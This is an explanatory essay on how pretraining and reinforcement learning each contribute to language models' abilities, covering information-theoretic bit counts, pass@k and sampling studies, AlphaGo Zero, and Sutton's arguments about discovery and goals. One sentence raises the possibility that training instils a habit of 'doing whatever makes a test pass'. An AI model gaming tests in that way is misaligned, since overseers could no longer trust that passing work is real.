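Researchers measure information in bits. If a learner gave an event probability p, learning that it happened supplies −log₂ p bits, so the result of a fair coin toss supplies one. Toby Ord applies this measure to both stages in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token of text. A model that already knows how common each token is can still learn about 11 bits. Once pretraining is well under way, the model can predict most tokens fairly well from context, and Ord estimates that it learns about 3 bits from each.

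A rollout that ends in pass or fail supplies at most one bit of information, however long it is. Ord considers 10,000 tokens a reasonable length for the first generation of reasoning models, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents on long software tasks he guesses a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that moving from pretraining to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

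One bit is the best case, because a verdict that the model could have predicted supplies less. In *bits per sample*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses the standard formula for the average information in a yes-or-no result with probability p of success:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Chance of success | Most bits per rollout |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.081 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 |
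| 0.001% | 0.00018 |

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts learns almost nothing from one more failure. Spread over 10,000 tokens, 0.011 bits per attempt is about a millionth of a bit per token. Patel adds that each tenfold rise in the success rate should take about the same compute, so a model that began with RL would spend most of its training in the lower rows of the table. This claim about compute is shaky because the scaling laws he relies on describe prediction loss, not success rates. But the table alone supports his main conclusion that RL can learn little unless pretraining has already given the model a reasonable chance of success.

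When both methods face the same question, RL can't supply more bits per sample than prediction, though Patel also charts it doing so once the success rate passes 50%. Anyone who knows the correct answer can work out whether a sampled answer is right, so learning only whether it is right can't provide more information. For example, suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Learning the correct answer supplies 1.49 bits on average, while sampling an answer and learning only whether it was right supplies 0.91.

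Ord stresses that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn from each signal, and that it may learn much less. Developers can get more than one bit from a rollout by giving partial credit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits this way. He also points out that some information is more valuable than the rest. Whether a program works nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly ever does.

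### What the few bits are about

That last caveat leads to a fuller reply to the information argument. The prediction loss covers every token, including the choice between "big" and "large" and the spelling of a stranger's name. Most of what it teaches has nothing to do with whether a proof is valid, so the useful part of the signal is mixed with everything else. RL supplies far fewer bits, but the verdict on a proof concerns only the outcome that the developer wants.

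A few bits of the right information can change a model's behaviour a lot if it already has the skills it needs. Identifying the best of 1,000 approaches to a problem takes only about 10 bits, while learning to read the problem takes vastly more. On this view, RL can quickly improve a good base model and still be useless for teaching a model language from scratch.

People who give this reply often make two empirical claims without offering data. One is that RL produces large gains in a few hundred steps, sometimes in as few as ten. The experiments below support a few hundred, at least on simple tasks. The other is that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successes does worse than RL, even though fine-tuning gives a signal at every token. The filtered fine-tuning that Samineni and colleagues tested kept up with GRPO, but it also trained on failures.

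Even if the claim about fine-tuning is true, it isn't strong evidence against the information argument. The model wrote those successful answers itself, so their tokens contain little information it didn't already have. The new information is which answers passed, and RL also receives that information.

Ord suggests that RL succeeds because it trades breadth for depth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became far better than people at particular Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. He expects RL on language models to bring large gains on the tasks developers choose and fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. Patel sees a sign of this in models that excel at coding competitions yet leave foreseeable bugs throughout a codebase. Both describe this as a guess, and the bit counts don't show whether it is right.

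### Giving the base model more attempts

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO, an RL algorithm, to its pretrained V3 base model with no supervised fine-tuning, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). It computed the rewards with simple rules, by matching answers, running code and checking the format of the response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model reasoned well, but its responses were hard to read and mixed languages. The paper attributes the mixing to the base model, whose training text was mostly in English and Chinese.

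For the full R1 model, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then ran RL, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples, including the best of the model's own answers, and finished with more RL. R1-Zero shows that a pretrained model can learn to reason at length through RL without first being fine-tuned on demonstrations. It does not show whether RL created that reasoning or whether the base model already reasoned this way on rare occasions and RL made it much more common.

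One way to find out is to let the base model try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts therefore has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions in this way. For mathematics they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, most of them trained by GRPO directly from the base model. The RL-trained models did better when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the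 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its success rate over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RL, it solves one 90% of the time and the other once in 10,000 attempts. Its average on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves the first and has about a 1% chance of solving the second.

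Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the models' rare correct answers. On the hardest school-mathematics questions that the models could still solve, the base model produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 questions, and the RL-trained model did so for 23. On difficult competition problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 respectively. The samples are small, but they are evidence against guessing as the main explanation.

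Yue and colleagues conclude that the RL methods they tested make models more efficient at finding solutions but add no new reasoning. They also found that distillation, in which a model imitates the reasoning of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. This makes it harder to divide credit between imitation and RL, because if the stronger model learned its reasoning by RL, the weaker one gets the results of RL through imitation. One of their coding comparisons started from a model already distilled in this way, so it tested what further RL adds to reasoning gained through distillation.

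A base model that succeeds once in 128 attempts is still not a substitute for the trained one. It is useful only to somebody who can recognise the correct answer, which takes the same kind of checker that RL uses. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to the methods in use at the time. They suggest that larger-scale training and longer interaction with an environment might change the result, and developers have since moved towards both.

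### Sampling more carefully

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get the gains of RL from a base model without training it further or checking its answers. They raised the probability of each complete response to a power α greater than 1, then rescaled so the probabilities added up to 1. This shifts probability from unlikely responses to likely ones.

Nobody can list every possible response, so the procedure revises one response repeatedly. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that the sampler picks a point in the response, keeps the text before it and writes a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours likelier responses. Karan and Du report that their single-answer results match, and sometimes beat, those of a leading RL method. The 2026 paper claims to improve on this by cutting where the model is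 least certain about the next token.

The method assumes that the more likely response is usually the better one. That assumption fails at the fork, where 70% of travellers take the worse road, A. With α = 4, the probability of A rises to 0.7⁴/(0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴) = 0.97, and the share of travellers who arrive falls from 62% to 51%. In mathematics, correct arguments may be more predictable than any particular mistake, but that could stop being true as problems get harder.

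A newer test supports that worry. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared power sampling with RL on Qwen3 base models, using the MATH-500 benchmark and the harder AIME competition problems. These are the success rates on one attempt for the model with 4 billion parameters:

| Problems | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
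| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |

The gain on AIME 2025 disappears when compared with the 13.3% that the same base model scored by always choosing the most likely token. For the 8-billion-parameter model, power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling on both AIME sets. The comparison limited answers to 8,192 tokens, and power sampling more often ended without an answer, so a longer limit might narrow the gap. Even so, sharpening the base model's output distribution didn't reproduce the effect of RL in this comparison.

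### A few decisions

The same researchers then asked where in a response the RL-trained model's advantage lies. At each position, they compared the two models' most likely tokens. The base model sampled as usual unless these differed, in which case the researchers inserted the RL-trained model's most likely token. They did so at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, this raised the success rate from 10.0% to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL.

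The base model wrote 96% of the tokens. The responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so the RL model chose about 250 per response, and each choice affected everything after it. Together, these choices changed the direction of the whole argument. The responses were also nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL-trained model habitually did, raised its success rate to 13.2%, which accounted for 35% of the gain. The rest depended on which tokens were chosen later. When the procedure stopped at the same kinds of disagreement but inserted the base model's own most probable token, success reached only 14.7%. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait", which the RL-trained model used far more often, didn't reproduce the benefit either.

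Mixing the two models also preserved variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL-trained model 61.4%. A model can therefore gain some of what RL adds without the loss of range that Yue and colleagues observed.

Venhoff and colleagues suggest in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) that a base model already has reasoning moves, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step, and that RL mainly teaches it when to use them. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and a classifier derived from the reasoning model decided when to trigger each kind of move. They triggered a move by applying a direction in the base model's internal activity that they had found to produce it. If the hybrid performed like the reasoning model, the base model would have lacked mainly the timing.

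The construction doesn't completely isolate timing. Venhoff and colleagues fitted the directions by making the base model predict the reasoning model's next token where the two disagreed, so the directions could carry information about how the reasoning model performs a move as well as which move it makes. The account fits the results of Zhang, Lu and colleagues, but neither experiment establishes that every useful move was present before RL.

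### When RL adds a solution

Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that RL can find solution methods absent from the base model, given enough training on unfamiliar kinds of task. On some tasks, their 1.5-billion-parameter base model failed in every sample, while the RL-trained version always succeeded.

A model that has never been seen to succeed at a task may still have a nonzero chance of success. Suppose a task has 20 steps, one wrong step ruins the attempt, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It completes the task with probability 0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model completes the task with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. RL has refined steps that the model already got right one time in ten, but completing the task is a new ability, because no feasible number of attempts by the base model would have succeeded. Pass@k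 can't distinguish this ability from a method that the base model could never have used, because both look new.

At a success rate of 10⁻²⁰, though, the model would never get a first success for RL to reinforce. To raise its success rate on each step from 10% to 95%, it would need partial credit or easier tasks to practise on. It would complete a two-step version of the task once in a hundred attempts, which is often enough to start learning.

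*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this on a simple task with three small models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One operation moved the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. Problems combined the two operations in sequences of two to four steps. Each model had 64 attempts at 150 problems before RL, then received 150 GRPO updates in which only fully correct solutions earned a reward.

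The three models that had learned both operations separately could perform either almost perfectly, but all scored zero on combined problems before RL. Two still scored zero afterwards, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to an average of 48%. According to its training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL, and those rare successes were evidently enough for RL to improve it.

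A few demonstrations of combined operations made a large difference. These are the average success rates on one attempt for Qwen3-1.7B, which had already learned both operations:

| Demonstrations of combinations | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% |

With 100 demonstrations, RL also raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 18% to 48%, so within that budget it did more than make known solutions reliable. Qu concludes that the effect of RL depends on the model's state beforehand. RL makes complete solutions more frequent if they are already common, and can extend what the model can do in practice if they are rare but reachable. If they are out of reach, RL does nothing, even when the model has all the component skills.

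This reconciles much of the evidence, but not all. Qu reports that Bansal and colleagues, in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applied RL to models partway through pretraining and improved their success on both single and repeated attempts. When they fine-tuned first, RL mostly narrowed the range of answers. But most of Yue and colleagues' mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to RL and still lost range, so the fine-tuning stage can't be the whole explanation.

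### Varying both stages

Most of these comparisons measure the effect of RL on one pretrained model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) also varied the amount of pretraining. They used chess, where solutions can be checked exactly and small models can play tolerably. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and trained them by RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct. They compared the two stages across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

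Models that better predicted held-out human games scored higher on puzzles after a given amount of RL, with an absolute rank correlation between loss and score of 0.93 to 0.99. Each tenfold increase in RL compute also brought a larger gain in models pretrained on more games.

When the budget for extra compute was small, it was better to continue pretraining, since RL on a weak model achieved little. As the budget grew, RL's share of the best mixture rose, from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters. These shares were best for solving a puzzle in one attempt. With 16 attempts per puzzle, RL barely helped the larger models and sometimes hurt them, while further pretraining often helped more.

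Shen and colleagues also examined individual moves. On easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it more often promoted correct moves that had been unlikely, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured. This would explain why success on one attempt can rise while success on many attempts stays flat. "Unlikely" here means a probability below 5%, but a move with a probability of 4% still has a 93% chance of appearing at least once in 64 samples.

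The researchers also tested the pattern on a 1-billion-parameter language model, applying RL to 14 versions pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Versions with longer pretraining again improved faster during RL and scored higher after it. The two stages therefore multiply each other's effects, as they did for the Minecraft agents, so the final ability can't be divided into a percentage from each.

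All this evidence comes from models well below the present frontier. The largest model in Yue and colleagues' main mathematics comparison has 32 billion parameters and dates from 2024, and the 2026 experiments use models of 8 billion or fewer. They mostly involve mathematics or puzzles with a single checked answer rather than long tasks with tools. Outsiders can't repeat the comparisons on the strongest closed models because the companies don't release their base models.

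### Bits of selection

Another method counts how far each stage raises the probability of success. Each doubling is one "bit of selection". Suppose a task has one correct answer, 20 tokens long, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. A network with random parameters would produce the answer about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Suppose that imitation raises this to one in a thousand and RL raises it to 90%. The credit is then

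imitation: log₂(10⁻³/10⁻¹⁰⁰) = 322 bits

RL: log₂(0.9/0.001) ≈ 10 bits.

The probabilities are invented, but the imbalance doesn't depend on their exact values. A random network is so far from useful behaviour that whichever training method first brings it close accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

Imitation also supplies most of the bits in the task with 20 steps. RL raises success from 10⁻²⁰ to 36%, which is 65 bits, over six times as many as in the first example. But a longer task is also harder for a random network. If each step takes five particular tokens, the random network succeeds with probability 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, and imitation supplies 1,595 bits in raising that to 10⁻²⁰. RL's share is then about 4%, compared with 3% in the first example. The percentage barely reflects RL's practical effect, which was to take the model from effectively never completing the task to completing it a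 third of the time.

This is a weakness if the purpose is to explain what a model can be used for. A rise in probability from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁹⁰ counts as 33 bits, although nobody could notice the difference, while a rise from 0.1% to 90% counts as only 10 bits, although it makes the model useful in practice. The method is better suited to asking where the content of a solution came from, such as the notation, the known theorems and the usual ways of combining them, and there it supports a large role for imitation.

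The reasoning that models write also supports this conclusion. A score for the final answer usually doesn't depend on how the reasoning is worded, so if RL had completely rebuilt a model's thinking, the reasoning might have become unreadable. R1-Zero's reasoning did become harder to read because it mixed languages, but they were still human languages. This evidence is weaker for models whose developers keep the reasoning readable, as DeepSeek did for R1. RL could also change how a model chooses its next step while the model continues to write ordinary sentences.

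### Small changes and large budgets

Bit counts can also be a poor guide to how much each source affects a model's behaviour. Storing the population of a small town uses some of a model's capacity but affects almost none of its behaviour. A habit of checking results, or of doing whatever makes a test pass, might take little information to specify and still affect nearly every task. A program for a whole learning algorithm can fit in 500 lines, which is perhaps 20 kilobytes, or 160,000 bits. At one bit per rollout, RL could in principle supply that many bits in 160,000 rollouts.

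The effect of beginning with "Alright" shows how much a small change can do in a model that already has the relevant abilities. If goals and ways of reasoning are similarly compact, RL could supply a tiny fraction of the information in a model and still largely determine how it behaves. But their compactness doesn't show that they come from RL, since a model can also learn to reproduce people's aims and habits of thought from human text during pretraining.

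The split of training compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) also doesn't establish how much of a model comes from each. Companies with the strongest models don't publish the split, and outside guesses for RL's share range from about a fifth to more than half, without firm evidence for any of them. If RL used half the compute, and pretraining supplied 10,000 times as many bits per unit of compute, RL would supply about 0.01% of the information.

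A developer could still be right to use half the compute budget for RL, even if most of what the model knows came from text. The sensible policy is to move compute between pretraining and RL until one more unit would help equally in either. Pretraining brings smaller gains as it grows, so a large part of the next budget can reasonably go to RL. The split therefore reflects how useful more of each kind of training would be, which can differ greatly from how much each contributed to the finished model.

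## Whether an imitator can go beyond its human teachers

Go offers a clean comparison between learning from people and learning from results. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started from random play and learned only from games against itself. For comparison, the researchers trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. Both networks trained for three days.

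The second network, trained on human games, became better at predicting human moves. On a test set of professional games, its top choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. But the self-play network played much better, and it beat the second network within its first 24 hours of training. The fork showed the same pattern, since the policy that arrived most often there also had the highest imitation loss.

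The comparison isn't perfectly even. The human games came from amateurs, so the imitator might have played better if it had learned from professionals. The two systems also used very different amounts of computing in their three days. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. Assuming 200 moves a game, that would take a single machine about 12 years.

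### The same loss with a better teacher

The self-play network also learned by copying. In each position, AlphaGo Zero ran a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network's own move probabilities. The moves that the search favoured were usually much stronger than those the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

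Here z is the result of the game (1 or −1), and v is the network's prediction of it. π(a) is the probability the search gave to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gave it. The last term keeps the parameters θ small. The middle term is the imitation loss, with the search as the expert. Silver and colleagues used the same formula for the comparison network, but replaced the search's probabilities with the human's move and gave less weight to predicting the winner.

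The two networks therefore differed mainly in whether they copied human players or a search. The quality of a collection of human games is fixed, but the search improves whenever the network does, because the network guides it. The results of finished games also correct the network's evaluation of positions. The network on its own remains weaker than the search it copies. In a larger version that trained for 40 days, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about three games in four.

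AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences that professionals play, then moved on to variations that nobody had known. It mastered "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in its training, although human beginners learn about them early.

A system that starts by imitating human games can still surpass human players. AlphaGo Master first learned to imitate people, then continued with RL, and beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. The larger AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, later beat Master 89–11. But Master also used some hand-written features, so the margin doesn't measure the effect of human data alone.

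### What Go supplies

Go has exact rules, so a search can compute exactly which position follows each move it tries. Practice takes only computing time, and a lost game harms nobody. Every game has a winner that a program can determine, so self-play produces a first success to learn from however badly both sides play. A surgeon has none of these advantages. Nobody can try 1,600 continuations of an operation before making a cut, and the result may take years to appear.

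Sutton draws the same boundary in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 conversation with him and his former student Khurram Javed. He says planning works in games because programmers know how the moves work, and in mathematics because Lean, a language and program for checking formal proofs, determines exactly where each step leads. Elsewhere, a system would have to learn how the world responds and then plan with what it had learned. Sutton says he knows of no system that does this, but allows that there may be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero is one, since it learned to predict the consequences of moves in Go, chess and Atari games and planned with those predictions. Javed makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that systems don't yet plan with abstractions they have discovered for themselves, as a person does when thinking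 of a journey as a flight and a taxi ride rather than millions of muscle movements.

### Averaging out mistakes

A system that learns by imitating people can sometimes outperform them without any reward signal. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer to continue records of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in the data. They prove that low-temperature sampling can make this possible. The temperature T sets how strongly the system favours likely actions. As in power sampling, each probability is raised to a power, here 1/T, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and when T is near zero the system almost always picks the most probable action.

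Suppose three players each choose the wrong move in a third of all positions, but never in the same positions as each other. In any position, two of the three find the best move. An imitator that can't tell whose game it is continuing gives the best move a probability of 2/3, so at T = 1 it is right as often as each player. Lowering the temperature turns its choice into a majority vote, which is right in every position. The next table compares this with the fork, where most travellers take the worse road.

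| Temperature | Best move in the chess example | Arrivals at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 51% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 50% |

The same setting helps when mistakes differ from person to person, because a majority vote cancels them, but it hurts at the fork, where most travellers make the same mistake and the vote makes it every time. A developer who has only a record of choices can't tell which case applies, because the record could show seventy travellers out of a hundred on road A whether A is the good road or the bad one.

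The gain in the chess example also depends on the imitator not knowing which player it is copying. If each record began with the player's name, the best prediction would be that player's usual move, mistakes included, rather than the move most players would choose. The imitator could then predict moves more accurately but play worse.

Averaging is also limited, because a vote can only pick an action that many people already favour. It would never have produced AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences. Lowering the temperature makes an imitator even less likely to choose such rare moves.

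### Predicting can be harder than writing

Predicting what people write can take more ability than writing it, because writers often have information or time that a reader lacks. Suppose a textbook author picks the primes 83 and 97, multiplies them, and prints "8,051 = 83 × 97". The author only had to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor 8,051 to predict what comes after the equals sign.

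The imitation loss is lower for a model with this extra skill, even when the skill exceeds human ability. Suppose the smaller factor is a single token. A model that knows only that it is one of the 25 primes below 100, and gives each the same probability, has a loss of ln 25, or about 3.2, on that token. A model that can factor has a loss of zero. Similarly, a model has a lower loss on a chemist's report if it can work out the yield from the description of the experiment, although the chemist only had to read it off a balance.

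However, rewarding a skill doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. If the primes have several hundred digits, no known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time, so the model's loss on them would stay high. Passages that give a product and then its factors are also a small part of the training text, so a network gains more by improving at everything else. Even a perfect predictor would write text that looked like people's, because the loss is lowest when its predictions match human text. Its extra skill would appear only when somebody gave it a product and asked for the factors.

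Text records results as well as choices, and this matters more in practice than factoring. Suppose the recordings at the fork include who reached the town. A good predictor then learns that 90% of travellers on road B arrive, but only 50% of those on road A. If it continues the record as a traveller would, it still takes A seven times in ten. But a user could ask it how likely a traveller is to arrive by each road, and always take the better one. The user would then arrive 90% of the time, as often as with RL, although the predictor's parameters came from imitation alone.

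The method does better than the travellers here because of its rule for using the predictions, which did not come from the imitation loss. The method needs records of people who took the better road, and it fails if a hidden factor affected both their choices and their results, as in the example of the flooded roads. If nobody has taken a third road, the predictor can only extrapolate from similar roads.

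### Learning that keeps going

All these gains come from what was in the recordings. People and programs such as AlphaGo Zero can keep learning when they have no examples to copy. Some critics of language models argue that imitation can't reproduce this ability, because an imitator can copy what a learner does at a given stage but not how the learner improves.

For example, suppose a transformer learns to predict the moves from the first 36 hours of AlphaGo Zero's training run, with each game labelled with the hour it was played. Its developers then freeze its parameters, as is usual before people use a model. If asked for a game from hour 10, the transformer should play much as AlphaGo Zero did then. But to produce a game from hour 72, it would have to play at a level that appears nowhere in its data.

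The real program reached that level by updating its parameters 700,000 times over the three days. Each update used 2,048 positions, or about 1.4 billion in all. The frozen transformer would need to get the same improvement from the text in its history and its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing that text.

A thought experiment extends this to science by imagining many copies of a frozen model sealed in a data centre for 100 years, with a virtual world to explore and no contact with the outside. Gifted people sealed in there would presumably develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy, since people invented language and mathematics without anyone to copy. The critics expect much less from the models, because any new idea would stay in their notes and never become part of the network that reads them. On this view, a longer memory only prevents information from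 being lost. A perfect set of notes wouldn't turn a 15-year-old into an expert the way 20 years of working in a field can.

One objection is that a good enough imitator would also imitate how people learn, since human text contains many examples of people learning. In principle this is right, because an ideal predictor that considered every possible program would eventually find the learner's program and could run it forward. The critics reply that real transformers cover a far narrower range of programs. A trained transformer performs a fixed set of calculations for each token, and these are unlikely to include a different learning algorithm, with its own network and update rule, running for millions of steps.

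This reply is plausible but rests on judgement. Transformers can apparently reproduce a few steps of parameter updating within their activations, and the agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained by imitation learned about new causal systems without changing their parameters. Both results cover only short stretches of learning, so we can't infer from them how far a model with fixed parameters could get in a day, a year or a century.

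The objection is stronger if the models in the sealed data centre can write and run programs. They could write a learning algorithm, train new networks on data from the virtual world, and replace themselves with the result. The critics would say that the new training code, not imitation, was doing the learning. That is a fair description, but their conclusion then rules out less, because even if a frozen imitator cannot learn without limit, it might still be able to build a system that can.

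Developers also choose to freeze the parameters, which imitation does not require. Javed gives the example of the coding tool Cursor, whose developers update its autocomplete model with large batches of data from its users. Updating a network on one new example at a time tends to damage what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton believes the right algorithm would solve this problem. He suggests giving every parameter its own learned rate of change, so that most barely change when a new example arrives. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems of this kind, so they have a stake in the idea's success.

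Even if it forgot nothing, an imitator that updated every day would need new recordings to imitate. It could keep up with people's discoveries outside the sealed data centre, but inside it would have only its own output and the virtual world's responses. Predicting those responses could improve its model of that world, but it would still need a way to decide which of its own actions were worth repeating.

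### New and good at the same time

In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded talk on AI in science and mathematics, Sutton starts from an old joke about a reviewer who finds a piece of research both novel and good, except that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. He thinks this describes generative AI exactly. In his view, a model's output is good when it follows the data, because the data were good, and new when it departs from the data by chance, but it is never both at once.

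Sutton defines discovery as three steps: producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the best. Evolution, the scientific method and RL all work this way. A pretrained model can produce variations because sampling involves chance. But Sutton argues that supervised learning leaves it with no way to evaluate them when it runs, so any good new idea it produces is lost. A person can supply the evaluation, for instance by choosing the best of ten generated pictures. To make discoveries by itself, a system needs access to a clear goal, such as checkmate or a valid proof.

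This fits what Yue and colleagues found. The base models they tested often produced a correct argument among many attempts, but someone had to pick it out.

Sutton's claim that output is never both new and good is too strong. A model that has learned the rule for addition can correctly add two numbers that never appeared together in its training data, so its answer is both. Sutton could reply that a sum is hardly a discovery. The agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained are a harder case for him, because they learned to choose well in unfamiliar systems by imitating demonstrations that included evaluation as well as action. Human text also contains many examples of people checking an idea and rejecting it. A model can learn to imitate those checks, although it may also miss the errors that people usually miss.

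One of Sutton's own examples also counts against his argument. He lists several systems that have found things that are both new and good, including AlphaGo, the theorem prover AlphaProof, the programming tool Claude Code and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind trained AlphaFold largely on known protein structures, which is supervised learning, and many of its predictions for other proteins were new and accurate. If a regularity in the data also holds beyond the recorded cases, a system can find it by prediction alone, though confirming the result may require laboratory work.

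A weaker version of Sutton's claim still holds. A system that is to move far from what its data support needs some way to tell good departures from bad ones, and the imitation loss doesn't provide one. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* points out that he is criticising "ordinary" generative AI, without added search, checkers or RL. He accepts that some language models have gained abilities beyond supervised learning, and applies the limitation only to the extent that they still depend on supervised learning.

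### What a new theorem would show

Mathematics looks like the best place to test Sutton's claim, because a program can check a proof. A person or a model writes a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows. An accepted proof shows that the formal statement is true given the axioms, but somebody still has to check that the statement means what the mathematicians intended and that nobody had already proved it. An ordinary written proof has much weaker support until experts have read it. A count of a model's new theorems is therefore of little use without knowing how many have formal proofs, who compared the statements with the original problems, and how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

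Even a new theorem that passed every check wouldn't refute Sutton if it came from a model trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning (RL). Developers use automatic checks as rewards during RL, and can use them again afterwards to pick the best of many attempts. Such a system generates different attempts, evaluates them and keeps what works, which is why AlphaProof is on Sutton's list. The theorem also wouldn't show that RL was responsible, since the base model might have produced the decisive idea in rare cases without it.

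Suppose a base model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving some unsolved theorem on each attempt. If it makes 10,000 attempts and Lean checks them all, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 = 63%.

The ideas came from a model trained only by imitation, with no reward changing its parameters, and the Lean proof checker evaluated them. By Sutton's definition this would be a discovery, but it would come from the model and the checker together.

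Failures are just as hard to attribute. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that a modern language model could plausibly prove theorems from established premises but can't come up with new premises, as a physicist does when turning an imagined scene into an axiom. He proposes that models of the physical world, built from several kinds of sensory data, could supply this ability. This is a position paper, and its claim is about the structure of language models more than any one stage of their training.

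In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to judge research ideas that language models had derived from those scientists' own papers, and 6,749 responded. If current models do lack the imagination that the title describes, imitation might be responsible, since it favours what people would usually write, but so might RL, which can narrow the range of answers a model gives.

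A direct test would start with a base model whose training text ended before anyone had solved the test problems. The model would make a fixed number of attempts, and researchers would use a checker to select proofs but not to train the model. They would then repeat the test on the same model after RL. The training text would also have to exclude text written by RL-trained models, which is difficult now that developers generate trillions of tokens for pretraining. The Go comparison was possible because one team trained both networks and controlled what each learned from.

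## Whether prediction can give a system goals of its own

A language model playing a travel agent may write, "I'll find you a cheaper ticket." Goals could be involved in at least three ways. The model might be pursuing accurate prediction, which is what pretraining measured. The persona, meaning the character that the text portrays, might have the goal of finding a cheaper ticket. Or the trained network might have that goal itself, or some other goal that it keeps whichever character it writes. Any of these could be true without the others, just as a novelist can write about a burglar who wants a necklace without wanting it herself. People who disagree about whether language models have goals are often talking about different possibilities.

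### Is predicting the next token a goal?

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton followed the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested next-token prediction as a language model's goal, Sutton replied, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." His reason was that predicting tokens does not influence which tokens arrive.

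This is accurate for pretraining, where the model's predictions don't affect the next passage. But once somebody runs the model, its outputs become its later inputs. If accurate prediction were its goal, it should then steer towards text that is easy to predict. Training with the imitation loss doesn't produce this behaviour, as a small example shows. Suppose half of a collection of forms begin with "Ticket", always followed by "single", and the other half begin with "Name", followed by one of eight equally common names. A good predictor has a loss of zero after "Ticket" and ln 8, or 2.08, after "Name".

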